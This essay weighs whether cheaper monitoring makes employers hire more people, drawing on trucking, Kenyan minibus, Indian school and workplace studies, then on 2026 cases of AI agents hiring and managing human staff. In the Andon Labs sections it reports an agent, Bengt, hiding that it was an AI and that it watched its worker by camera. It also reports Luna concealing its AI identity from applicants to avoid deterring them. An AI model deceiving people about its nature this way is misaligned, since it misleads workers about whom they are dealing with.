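If the cost of monitoring workers deters employers from hiring them, cheaper monitoring should change whom employers hire and on what terms. The arrival of AI on freelance sites is a poor test of this because it changed the price of the work as well as the difficulty of managing it. Better evidence comes from employers who gained a cheap new way to monitor their workers while the work itself stayed much the same.

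### Computers in American trucks

A grocery wholesaler can deliver goods in its own trucks or pay an outside carrier. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard (2003) studied how this choice changed between 1987 and 1997, when on-board computers spread through the industry. About half of the tractor-trailers in their data were in shippers' own fleets.

Shippers tend to use their own trucks when drivers have to do more than drive, partly because the extra work is hard to monitor and schedule. Drivers who deliver to shops often unload, sort and store the goods, and some handle up to 40,000 pounds a day. A driver who unloads slowly can make up the time by speeding between stops, and the company can't tell because it knows only the distance and the arrival times. Scheduling matters to outside carriers because they make money by keeping their trucks full, and to line up a load for the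 return trip they need to know when a truck will be free. Fleet managers told Baker and Hubbard that they could predict the length of a simple delivery to within half an hour, but a delivery with a lot of unloading only to within two or three hours.

Some companies installed trip recorders, which cost about $500 in 1992. These logged the truck's speed, sudden braking and the length of each stop, and the driver handed in the data at the end of the trip, often on a floppy disk. Others paid $3,000 to $4,000 for a dispatch system, which recorded the same things and also tracked the truck's location and let dispatchers send the driver messages on the road. Without a dispatch system, long-distance drivers had to pull over every three or four hours and find a phone.

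Trip recorders are useful mainly for monitoring, because their data arrive after the trip, too late to help a dispatcher fill the truck. They make it easier to employ drivers who both drive and unload, as shippers' own fleets do. Dispatch systems help match trucks with loads as well as monitor drivers. Outside carriers gain more from this matching, because they know many customers along a route and keep the profit from a good match. Baker and Hubbard therefore expected trip recorders to favor shippers' own fleets and the extra features of dispatch systems to favor outside carriers.

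They tested this with Census Bureau surveys of truck owners, sorting the trucks into narrow groups, such as New Jersey trucks hauling chemicals long distances in tank trailers, and following each group over time. Hardly any trucks had computers in 1987, but 34 percent did by 1997. When trip recorders spread to an extra 20 percent of a group's trucks, the share in shippers' own fleets rose by about 2 percentage points. When 20 percent of a group's trucks had dispatch systems instead of trip recorders, outside carriers' share was about 3 points higher. Better monitoring made no difference for cargo that drivers rarely handle, such as lumber and machinery, which supports the explanation about unloading.

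But the companies chose whether to install the computers, and something else may have led to both that choice and the change in who owned the trucks. A shipper whose routes became more regular, for example, might have bought trip recorders and also started running its own trucks. Baker and Hubbard tried to rule this out by using factors that affect how valuable a computer is but shouldn't affect who owns the truck, such as how much a group's trucks drive outside their home state. The results pointed the same way as before but were too imprecise to separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of better dispatching.

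Their companion paper, *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), examines when drivers own their trucks. A driver who owns his truck takes care of it because he pays for the wear, while a company driver may prefer to drive fast and then take a longer break. But an owner can also refuse a load, or drive off with the truck during a dispute over one. If a trip recorder reveals how a company driver treats the truck, he has a reason to be careful even if he doesn't own it. The share of trucks owned by their drivers fell by about 30 percent between 1987 and 1992, and Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall to on-board computers. But in a simpler calculation that covered all the groups, the effect was small and statistically insignificant.

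Fuel use gives a rough idea of how much better the drivers drove. Long-haul trucks with trip recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon when driven by company drivers and 0.13 more when driven by their owners. Mechanics can use the data to maintain either kind of truck, so Baker and Hubbard attribute the difference of 0.16 miles per gallon to better driving. That difference was worth about $620 a year for a truck that covered 100,000 miles, enough to pay for a $500 recorder in about ten months. The comparison is not very precise because few owner-drivers had recorders.

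Lafontaine and Slade's formula for the best commission predicts this shift toward company drivers. In the earlier example, reducing the error variance in the employer's observation of effort from 1 to a quarter lowers the best commission from a third to a sixth, which makes the worker more like a salaried employee. Cheaper monitoring was therefore bad for some independent drivers, even though it made drivers in general easier to manage. Barzel expected clear standards to increase outsourcing, since an employer who can measure finished work more easily has more reason to buy it from outsiders. By contrast, easier monitoring of the work itself gives an employer more reason to hire staff.

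### Minibuses in Nairobi

*Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) reports an experiment on Kenyan minibuses, which avoids the problem of companies choosing their own technology. The owner of a minibus usually hires a driver by the day and sets a revenue target, which averaged about $31 in the study. The driver keeps whatever he earns beyond the target and the owner pays for repairs, so the driver can gain extra fares by taking a potholed shortcut around a traffic jam, even if it breaks an axle. Owners phoned their drivers and occasionally posted observers along the route, but they saw little of what the drivers did.

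The researchers put tracking devices in 255 minibuses whose owners each managed only one. For six months, a randomly chosen half of the owners could use an app that showed where their bus went, how long and how far it drove, and how many safety violations the driver committed. All the drivers knew about the device, but the researchers didn't tell them whether the owner could see the data.

Owners with the app cut the daily target by about 5 percent, which reduced the pressure on drivers to take risks, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). Repair costs fell by about 45 percent, and by the fourth month profits were almost 14 percent higher than for owners without the app. A working-paper version, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), reports that repair savings reached $2 a day by the sixth month.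 The device cost $125, which an owner could recover in under three months. It reduced both the expected loss from a driver and the time an owner spent monitoring him.

The drivers did less well. They earned about as much as before, but by the sixth month they were working nearly an hour and a half longer each day, in a job that already took 14 hours. Using a model of the contract, Kelley and colleagues estimate that monitoring made the arrangement worth $31 (about 7 percent) less to the average driver and $41 more to the owner. About three quarters of the owner's gain came at the driver's expense. Yet 98 percent of drivers said they preferred working with the device, because owners trusted them more. Honest drivers had previously struggled to convince suspicious owners that they had followed instructions. The model assigns no value to a better relationship with the owner, so it may overstate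 the drivers' loss.

Unlike in American trucking, independent drivers did not become employees. That isn't surprising, since all these owners already hired someone to drive. The owners kept the same form of contract but changed the target and what they asked the driver to do.

Cheaper monitoring may also have increased the number of jobs. By the end of the experiment, owners with the app had 0.145 more vehicles on average than owners without it, or about one extra minibus for every seven owners. If each extra minibus needed a driver, these owners hired more people. But Kelley and colleagues call the evidence of expansion suggestive, and the extra minibuses may have taken some passengers from those already on the route, so employment in the whole industry may have risen by less.

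### Cameras in Indian schools

Monitoring is more useful if an employer can act on what it learns. The charity Seva Mandir runs single-teacher schools in remote villages in Rajasthan, where teachers were absent on 44 percent of days. The charity had tried scolding them and threatening dismissal. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) describes an experiment in which it gave cameras to the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on each picture. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Seva Mandir collected the film every two months.

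Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' attendance and another 50 for each further day. A teacher who came for 20 days earned 1,000 rupees, or about $23. In 56 comparison schools, teachers earned 1,000 rupees however often they came. Seva Mandir could have dismissed them for repeated absences, but it fired nobody during the study.

Over 30 months, unannounced visitors found teachers absent 21 percent of the time in the schools with cameras and 42 percent in the comparison schools. When present, teachers in the schools with cameras were as likely to be teaching as those in the comparison schools, so they didn't offset their better attendance by working less in class. After a year, their students' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher.

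Pay alone can account for the teachers' improved attendance, without a separate effect from the cameras. Duflo and colleagues estimated how strongly teachers responded to pay by using changes in the reward for a day's work over the month. The bonus started after ten days, so a teacher who had worked only three days by the last week of the month had nothing to gain from coming in. On the first day of the next month, every day counted toward a bonus again. When the researchers set the bonus to zero in their model, it predicted attendance close to that in the comparison schools. The cameras let Seva Mandir pay for attendance without sending someone to every village.

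According to the model, Seva Mandir could have got the same attendance for 22 percent less money by paying a larger bonus of 75 rupees a day that started only after 21 days. An employer with better information may therefore need time to find a contract that makes good use of it.

### Who cheats when nobody checks?

Economists often assume that workers cheat whenever it pays. Under this assumption, if a false report earns a worker $2 and getting caught would cost him $50, he will cheat whenever the company checks fewer than one report in 25. Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor tested this assumption in 2002 at a company that raised donations by phone. Callers earned more when they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to report false ones. The company phoned some donors back to check, and the experiment varied how much of this checking the callers saw.

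When checks seemed rarer, some callers sharply increased their cheating, but many didn't change their behavior. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the study, those who took advantage tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. The two groups' responses, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones, differed by an estimated 78 percent.

An employer that treats people well may therefore need to check them less, once it knows which of them it can trust.

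### When monitoring makes people work worse

Monitoring can also reduce goodwill. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave 120 points to each student playing a worker. The worker chose how many to give to a student playing the employer, who received two points for every point given. The employer could set a minimum or leave the choice free. When the available minimum was 10 points, workers gave about 23 points on average if the employer left them free and 17.5 if the employer imposed the minimum. Many workers seem to have resented being distrusted. When the available minimum was 20 points, the two averages were close, so the tighter control roughly made up for the lost goodwill.

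Later attempts to replicate the result have mostly found a weaker effect. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times for a 2012 paper. Some workers still gave less when the employer controlled them, but the drop was usually too small to make control a bad idea. The game also differs from monitoring at work, since the employer restricts what the worker may do but doesn't watch the worker.

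*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment that was closer to an ordinary job. Researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some students' work for mistakes. Checking improved the quality of the work only when the penalties for errors were harsh. But it made students considerably less punctual, which the researchers weren't monitoring, whatever the penalty. About 10 percent of the students stole coins, and monitoring didn't affect the rate of theft. An employer who looked only at the error rate would have overestimated the benefit of monitoring.

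This didn't happen in the Indian schools, perhaps because teaching took little extra effort once a teacher had walked to the village. Monitoring one part of a job is riskier when workers can easily save effort on another part.

Software has since made it cheap to monitor many more kinds of work, with widely varying results. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by servers. Theft fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose by far more than the amount saved, apparently because servers who could no longer steal put more effort into selling. Aruna Ranganathan and Alan Benson (2020) found mixed effects in an Indian garment factory that began to measure each worker's output electronically. Productivity rose among workers who did simple work and fell among those who did complex work, because the count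 captured only part of what they did. That is discouraging for the objection's hardest cases, since employers most need help monitoring complex work.

Bradley Staats and colleagues (2017) studied hospital units that used electronic badges to record whether staff washed their hands. Compliance rose at first, then slipped after a couple of years. When the hospitals stopped tracking individuals, it fell below its level before monitoring began. An employer may have to keep paying for monitoring if it replaces people's own reasons for doing a job properly.

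Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 workers and found almost no average relationship between electronic monitoring and performance. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed. Employers used these systems for very different purposes, so monitoring may have produced large gains in some places and losses in others. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that cheap monitoring will reliably produce better work.

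Software that assigns tasks doesn't have to cause the same resentment. Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in a Chinese warehouse in which workers received their tasks from either an algorithm or a person. Those who got them from the algorithm worked faster and thought the process was fairer. However, clear instructions are easy to give in a warehouse, and a person still ran the company.

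### When the employer could do without the worker

The truck and minibus owners needed drivers, and the village schools could not open without teachers. When monitoring became cheaper, these employers could change the contract, choose different workers or expand. None of them could have done the work without people at trivial cost, but an AI might be able to.

Suppose again that a job takes an AI 30 seconds, that a person wants $20 to do it, and that the person's errors cost another $5 on average. If the AI spends 20 seconds instructing the person and checking the work, hiring saves it 10 seconds, which is worthwhile only if an hour of its time is worth more than $9,000. If automatic monitoring removes the 10 seconds of checking without letting more errors through, the threshold falls to $4,500, and some people would get work they otherwise wouldn't. But if the AI then learns to do the job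 in 10 seconds, hiring saves no time, because giving the instructions still takes 10 seconds.

Watching people closely also does little to prevent misunderstandings. Recording every keystroke the Indian programmers made wouldn't have taught them the German bank's undocumented business rules. The most successful devices in these studies measured fairly simple things, such as whether a teacher came to school or a driver left his route. A buyer of complex work would still have to explain what it wanted and judge whether the finished work met that request.

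Cheaper monitoring also can't help a worker whose wage alone exceeds the cost of a machine. The Nairobi drivers took home about $9.60 a day, so if a machine could drive the minibus as well for $5 a day, an owner would choose it over even a perfectly honest driver.

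## What has happened when AI systems hire and manage people?

In 2026 some AI agents became employers, hiring people through an online marketplace or running small businesses that a startup had set up to test them. These agents were far less capable than the AI in the objection, but they still had to instruct, monitor and check human workers.

### A marketplace with many workers and little work

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 and drew press attention as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people. A requester posts a task and a price, people apply, and the site holds the payment until someone completes the task. An agent can handle the requester's side entirely through software, but people can post tasks too.

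Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on February 20. A single listing can offer hundreds of places, for example to people willing to follow a social-media account, and these listings offered 12,049 in all. They attracted 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing and 7,815 for the most popular. But requesters seem to have filled only about 295 places, or 2.4 percent, and nine listings accounted for 194 of them.

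Of the 37 listings that requesters had marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. Some requesters may have closed a listing without hiring anyone. Others may have taken the work and disappeared, as Mehta and Deshkumar suspect. One of the two authors applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

The site was only weeks old, and many requesters may have been trying it out of curiosity, so this is weak evidence that agents found people too much trouble to hire.

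For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) took a larger snapshot on May 31, after more listings had accumulated. Of its 981 records, 980 came from RentAHuman and one came from a rival site. Another rival had no listings. Excluding advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779 listings, of which requesters had already cancelled 404 (52 percent). YeckehZaare doesn't treat cancellations as failed work, since a requester might cancel because the workers were no good, the job was no longer needed, or nobody suitable applied.

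Two people read each of the 779 listings and recorded what a worker would have to do or hand over, and a third settled their disagreements. Requesters wanted a photo in 37.1 percent of the listings, proof of the worker's identity in 30.9 percent, and work, availability or evidence on several occasions in 19.4 percent. Almost half of the listings involved physical action.

### Do agents ask for more proof than people do?

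Only 72 of the 779 listings labeled the requester as an agent or bot, and these came from 20 display names. Another 676 labeled the requester as human, and the rest were ambiguous.

| What the requester wanted | Agent or bot label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photo | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Physical action, proof of location or repeated checks | 75.0% | 55.3% |

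The combined figure for agents in the last row mostly reflects the kind of work they wanted. It is the same as the first figure for agents, so every agent listing it counts involved physical action. The last row is therefore weak evidence that AI employers watch their workers more closely than human ones do.

The difference in repeated checks also depends on a single display name, which appeared on half of the 72 agent listings and on 25 of the 28 that involved repeated checks. Without those listings, the agents' share falls to 8.3 percent, about half the human share.

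Thirty of the agent listings were for research fieldwork, and all 30 count toward the agents' combined figure of 75 percent. Without them, that figure drops to 57 percent. Research fieldwork made up 7.8 percent of the human listings. YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data and presents it as a hypothesis for a later study. Requesters or the site supply the labels, and a person may have been directing an "agent." On a scale from 0 to 5 of how much a worker has to prove or expose, 58.3 percent of agent listings and 55.9 percent of human ones scored at least 4. The listings are not good evidence that agents demand more proof than people do for similar work.

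### Who pays for the proof?

A photo of the finished job makes checking easier for the requester, but the worker has to take it. Some proof requires more than a minute with a phone. A worker may have to reveal their identity, post from a personal account, or travel somewhere to photograph the result of work they did remotely. YeckehZaare calls these requirements "proof burden" and points out that the advertised price doesn't show them.

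In the condition for profitable hiring, P(d − h) > w + E, requiring proof from the worker can reduce both the AI's handling time, h, and the expected loss from bad work, E. But it raises the reservation wage, w, because the worker now does part of the checking. Suppose someone would put up a poster for $20, but wants $26 if they also have to film it and upload the video from their own account. If an hour of the AI's time is worth $9,000 and the video saves it six seconds of checking, the AI saves $15 for an extra $6 in wages. If an hour is worth only $900, the AI saves $1.50, so the video is worthwhile only if it also prevents at least $4.50 of losses per job.

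An agent with no camera on the street has good reason to ask for a video, because it can't otherwise tell whether anyone put up the poster. Saving time is a poor reason to ask, since an hour of a current agent's time costs a few dollars.

Workers also bear the risk that a requester won't accept their proof. If a requester wrongly rejects one job in five, someone who needs $20 per job on average has to ask for $25. A dishonest or careless AI employer therefore makes human labor more expensive for itself, and probably for other AI employers that workers can't tell apart from it.

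This effect is hard to find in the listings. Those with a heavier proof burden had slightly fewer applications per place, but the relationship disappeared once YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been up. There may have been so many applicants that the extra demands didn't matter. Some of the "proof" was also the job itself, as when a requester pays for a photo of a building.

### Hiring a man to build a gym

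In *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, describes giving an agent called Bengt a computer, a phone and a camera and asking it to assemble a gym. Bengt found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through the camera, and paid him ten times the minimum wage. It didn't tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching.

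The worker told Andon Labs afterwards that he had already guessed, because Bengt "sounded like a bot" on the phone, and that he had no complaints. This is close to the best case for trade with an AI. The task was short, the instructions fitted into a phone call, and it was easy to check whether the gym was standing. Running a shop for months is much harder to supervise.

### The shop in San Francisco

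Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop run by an AI agent named Luna, on April 1, 2026. It gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude, chose the stock (mostly books, candles, prints and games), set the prices and opening hours, and advertised for staff.

According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, and offered some applicants a job after a single call. It sometimes didn't say it was an AI unless asked. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna's reasoning that disclosing this would "likely deter good applicants"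 before they had read about the role.

Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. That protects them from Luna's mistakes, but it also makes the shop less useful as a test of whether people would accept work from an AI. The staff may have been willing to work for Luna mainly because their formal employer was a company with human managers.

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

When Andon Labs asked Luna whether the shop had basic rules for its staff, Luna wrote an employee handbook, but then lost track of it. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal.

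One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday. Luna had the information to track this, because the employee clocked in and often messaged ahead. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* describes a morning when the employee said they would arrive at 10:45. Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" because the shop was always quiet before 11, and the employee clocked in at 11:08. Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, which summarizes a report by The Decoder.

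Eventually someone at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning. The staff member replied that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place and asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this reply, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* reports that Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, admitted to Time that the staff member's question was "a leading question".

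Reports conflict about whether Luna had warned the employee earlier. The Next Web says Luna had spent months issuing escalating warnings and arranging extra training. According to Andon Labs' own account, as relayed by Mint, Luna excused each late arrival and gave no warning. Luna cited "no prior formal step on file" as a reason not to dismiss the employee. If the employee had received warnings, they seem to have come from the people at Andon Labs, which would explain why Luna had no record of them.

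Andon Labs announced the decision on August 14 as the first known case of an AI boss firing a person. That overstates Luna's role, since a person noticed that the problem needed attention, supplied the missing facts and hinted at the answer. Petersson said, "We saw that a human boss would probably fire them much sooner."

### Was it a lack of judgment?

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal scenario three times on each of seven AI models. TechFeed reports that four recommended dismissal every time and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20 percent of runs. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs concluded the most advanced models would have made the same decision as Luna and weaker ones would have been less likely to.

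Most of these models could apparently judge the case when they had to decide it, but Luna's trouble came earlier, before anyone had asked it to decide anything. It could react quickly to a single event. When the door camera showed that an employee had left the shop unattended during a shift, Luna immediately ordered them back and recorded a "significant performance issue". Another time, it saw an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour and updated the handbook, according to the magazine Success.

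Lateness is harder to deal with in this way because each instance is easy to excuse. Opening 20 minutes late on a slow morning does a shop little harm, and a manager who judges each morning separately might reasonably excuse it every time. Only a manager who keeps count and remembers what it said it would do will see the problem. Luna made a similar mistake even after upgrading to a newer model, Claude Fable 5. In July an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue".

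This limits what better monitoring can do. Cameras improved attendance in the Indian schools because pay depended on the pictures. Luna had a camera and a time clock, but for months nothing happened to an employee who came late.

The employee was unreliable by any ordinary standard. A colleague who spoke to Pirate Wires for *The first human fired by AI* (2026) agreed, and called working for Luna "the easiest job I've ever had". But we can't know how unreliable the same person would have been under a manager who objected the first time they were late. Some of the lateness may have been moral hazard that Luna created by excusing it, so it may not all be evidence that humans make poor workers.

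Luna was no stricter when it looked for a replacement. One applicant had several warning signs, including frequent job changes, which Luna took as evidence of broad experience. The different models recommended hiring this person in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed employee's behavior, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring the applicant. Andon Labs insisted on at least one successful reference check, so the applicant didn't get the job.

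An employer can reduce handling costs by choosing reliable people at the start. Luna saved time on selection but then needed people at Andon Labs to intervene. The handling time in this experiment therefore includes the time people spent supervising the AI, which the shop's accounts may not show.

### Costs for the workers

Luna's mistakes also wasted its employees' time. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed everyone asking if somebody could come in. In June, two visitors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. Customers normally order by talking to Luna on the shop's telephone, and Luna hadn't authorized the employee on duty to take a payment. The sale took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. Even a perfectly reliable employee couldn't have done more for these customers, because Luna was causing the delay.

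Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where a Gemini-based agent called Mona manages human baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One delivery arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on his day off. Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations* reports that a barista found the pay competitive but said Mona often contacted him outside working hours and overlooked his requests for time off.

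Like proof requirements, a disorganized manager makes a job less attractive and should raise the pay people ask for. Some people would presumably accept lower pay from a lenient manager, but the business bears the cost of the leniency. Andon Labs reported that Luna and Mona between them approved all 26 requests for leave and gave no warning for 27 late arrivals. According to *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), LobsterBlog's commentary on the experiment, seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed.

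Luna also agreed to an employee's request to work seven days a week, which may have broken California labor law. Andon Labs was the legal employer, so it would have been liable for any violation.

### Did hiring people pay?

Neither business had made a profit. Luna's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. Petersson told Time that Luna's approach to management and its business decisions both contributed to the losses.

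It is hard to say how much of the loss was due to the AI's management. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and the balance fell by $38,814. If the rent came out of that balance, it would account for nearly all of the fall. A human manager with the same lease might also have lost money in the first months. Because Andon Labs is the employer, some staff costs may be in its accounts rather than the shop's.

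The café's early figures are also hard to interpret. It took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs.

### Work that the agents couldn't do themselves

Luna couldn't stand behind a counter, Mona couldn't make coffee and Bengt couldn't bolt a gym together. People had an absolute advantage in all this work because the agents couldn't do it at all. Fortune (2026) likewise describes Andon Labs' agents as employing humans for physical tasks they can't do themselves. Petersson expects this to continue. In an interview quoted in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, he said AIs will create a lot of economic value but will be "bottlenecked by physical labour".

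About half of the RentAHuman listings involved no physical action, but many of those jobs still required something an AI doesn't have, such as a real person's identity or social-media account.

The objection is about a different case, in which the AI could do the job itself and has to decide whether handing it to a person would save time. When the AI can't do the job, it compares the cost of hiring with the value of having the job done at all. Suppose a shop earns $300 a day before wages if someone is there to open it and nothing otherwise, and the employee costs $160 a day, leaving $140. If the manager is an agent that costs $4 an hour, supervising the employee for the whole eight-hour day costs $32, and the shop still makes $108. On these terms, even a very inefficient manager can employ people at a profit.

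If an hour of the AI's time were worth $9,000, the same $140 would pay for only 56 seconds of supervision a day. At its current speed, Luna could hardly have read and answered messages, checked the door camera and kept an attendance record in that time. So an AI whose time was that valuable might leave the shop closed, even though it had no body and the employee was never late.

Andon Labs could probably measure how close its agents are to such a limit. It could use the logs of Luna's and Mona's work to add up the computing time each agent spent on interviews, rotas, messages and checks, and the hours people spent correcting the agents' work. The published accounts include counts of late arrivals and leave requests, but not the total time it took to manage each employee.

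## Which of these costs fall as an AI becomes more capable?

Luna lost track of its own handbook, but supervising people is a skill, and AI systems can get better at it. The strongest reply to the objection builds on this point. An AI capable enough to make human work look slow and careless should also be able to explain a job and spot mistakes quickly, so the gap in ability that makes people poor workers would also make them easy to manage.

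This reply is half right. In the earlier example, an hour of AI time was worth $4,500, and the AI paid $25 in wages and mistakes to free 40 seconds worth $50, for a gain of $25. That gain survives if handling speeds up as much as the task does and AI time becomes more valuable at the same rate. But suppose the AI becomes ten times as fast at both, so that hiring frees only 4 seconds, while AI time becomes so abundant that an hour is still worth $4,500. Those 4 seconds are worth $5, so paying $25 to free them would lose $20.

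Supervising the person now costs only $2.50, down from $25, but the person still loses the job because cheaper AI time makes both supervision and the AI's own work nearly free.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* models people who hand work to an AI. It separates a worker's ability to find errors in delegated work from their efficiency at doing the job alone. Workers who are better at finding errors delegate more, and workers who are more efficient alone delegate less. If the roles are swapped so that an AI employs people, an AI that improves at both might hire more people or fewer, depending on which ability grows faster.

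### What an AI can and cannot speed up

| Cost | Who spends the time or money | As the AI gets faster |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions and answering questions | AI | Takes less AI time |
| Watching the work | AI | Takes less AI time |
| Checking the result | AI | Takes less AI time, but so does the task |
| Reading, learning, traveling and working | Person | Changes little |
| Reservation wage | AI pays the person | No reason to fall |
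| Errors and delay | AI | May rise |

An AI can write a 2,400-word brief in seconds, but someone who reads 240 words a minute needs ten minutes to read it, which costs $5 at $30 an hour. A more capable AI might write a brief half as long, or reduce travel by hiring someone who lives next door to the job. But the person still has to read the brief, and better reasoning alone doesn't make fixing a roof any faster.

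The cost of these minutes depends mostly on people's reservation wage, which depends on what else they could do with their time and what else they have to live on. That wage might even rise if AI made people rich enough to turn down dull work.

Human slowness becomes a bigger problem as AI gets faster, if the rest of a project has to wait for the human. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of AI work and 2 hours of human work, one after the other. The human part is about 2 percent of the total. If the AI's part shrinks to one hour and the human part still takes two, the human part is two thirds of the total. Cutting an hour from it would then shorten the project by a third, instead of about 1 percent. An AI in a hurry would give up a lot to remove the human step, while one with many other projects might not mind the wait.

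The cost of giving instructions may fall more slowly than the AI's writing speed suggests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI systems should delegate work, borrows the idea of an authority gradient from aviation. When two people differ greatly in ability or rank, the senior one may overestimate what the junior one knows and leave things out, and the junior one may be afraid to object. The German bank had this problem with programmers who seldom admitted that they didn't understand.

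A very capable AI might avoid misunderstandings by predicting exactly what each person would get wrong. But the more its plans rely on ideas that people don't have, the more it has to explain, unless it can separate out a part that makes sense without those ideas.

### When is checking cheaper than doing?

Sudoku is the standard example of a task that takes much more effort to do than to check. Solving a hard puzzle can mean trying and abandoning many combinations, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) finds a similar gap in online research. Identifying a video game from a set of clues may take many searches, but checking whether a suggested game fits takes only a few. The gap widened as the questions got harder, which is encouraging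 for people because hard questions are where help would be most useful to an AI.

A better AI can narrow the gap, however. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone who can check answers can also find one, by proposing candidates and testing each of them. The difference between checking and doing is therefore the cost of the search. (Whether it is always possible to avoid a long search when answers are quick to check is the P versus NP question, which is still open.)

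Suppose an AI can test a candidate answer in a thousandth of a second and usually has to test 60,000 to find a correct one. The search takes a minute, so if AI time costs $9,000 an hour, a correct answer from a person saves almost $150, before subtracting wages and the cost of giving instructions. If the AI learns to guess well enough to need only 100 candidates, the person's answer saves only about 25 cents, even though checking it is still 100 times faster than finding it.

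A more capable AI doesn't make every search shorter. If a person walks along a mile of pipe to look for a leak, the AI can confirm what they find from a photograph, but someone still has to walk the pipe even if the AI gets better at guessing where the leak is.

In jobs at the other extreme, checking the work means nearly repeating it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku with factual questions, for which confirming an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Judgments about raw data have the same problem, since you can't check whether someone has read an X-ray correctly without looking at the X-ray yourself.

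*Delegation and Verification Under AI* includes a case of this kind, in which a person checks an AI. A clinician took an average of 172.5 seconds to read a case alone and 116.8 seconds when shown an AI's reading. The paper uses a model to estimate that checking took 106.7 of those 116.8 seconds, or 62 percent of the time needed to read a case without AI, and that the checks caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 45 percent of cases when working alone and in 39 percent with the AI's help. The exact numbers mean little because they come from one clinician and 38 cases, but they show that checking can take more than half as long as doing the whole job and still miss most of the AI's errors.

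An AI would examine the X-ray much faster, but it would then have its own reading and little use for the person's, except perhaps as a second opinion. If it couldn't see the original evidence, as when a nurse judges from a patient's manner that he is confused, it would have to trust the nurse or pay for another visit.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper about scientists who delegate research to AI, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. Checking a literature summary properly means going back to the original papers, which whoever writes the summary reads anyway. A checker who skips some of the reasoning can miss errors that build on one another.

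Doing a task can even be easier than checking someone else's work. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has many right answers, producing one may take less work than judging somebody else's. A cook can make a soup without peanuts by leaving them out, but would find it harder to tell whether a stranger's soup contains any. Similarly, an AI can find it easier to solve a problem by a simple method of its own choosing than to check a person's unusual solution.

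Still, AI systems seem to be better at judging difficult work than at producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that each of three models graded its own steps on hard mathematics problems accurately more often than it produced correct steps. The result concerns accuracy, not time, so it doesn't show that checking would be cheap, but it suggests that an employer could use a weaker, cheaper AI as the checker.

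### Waiting for the outcome

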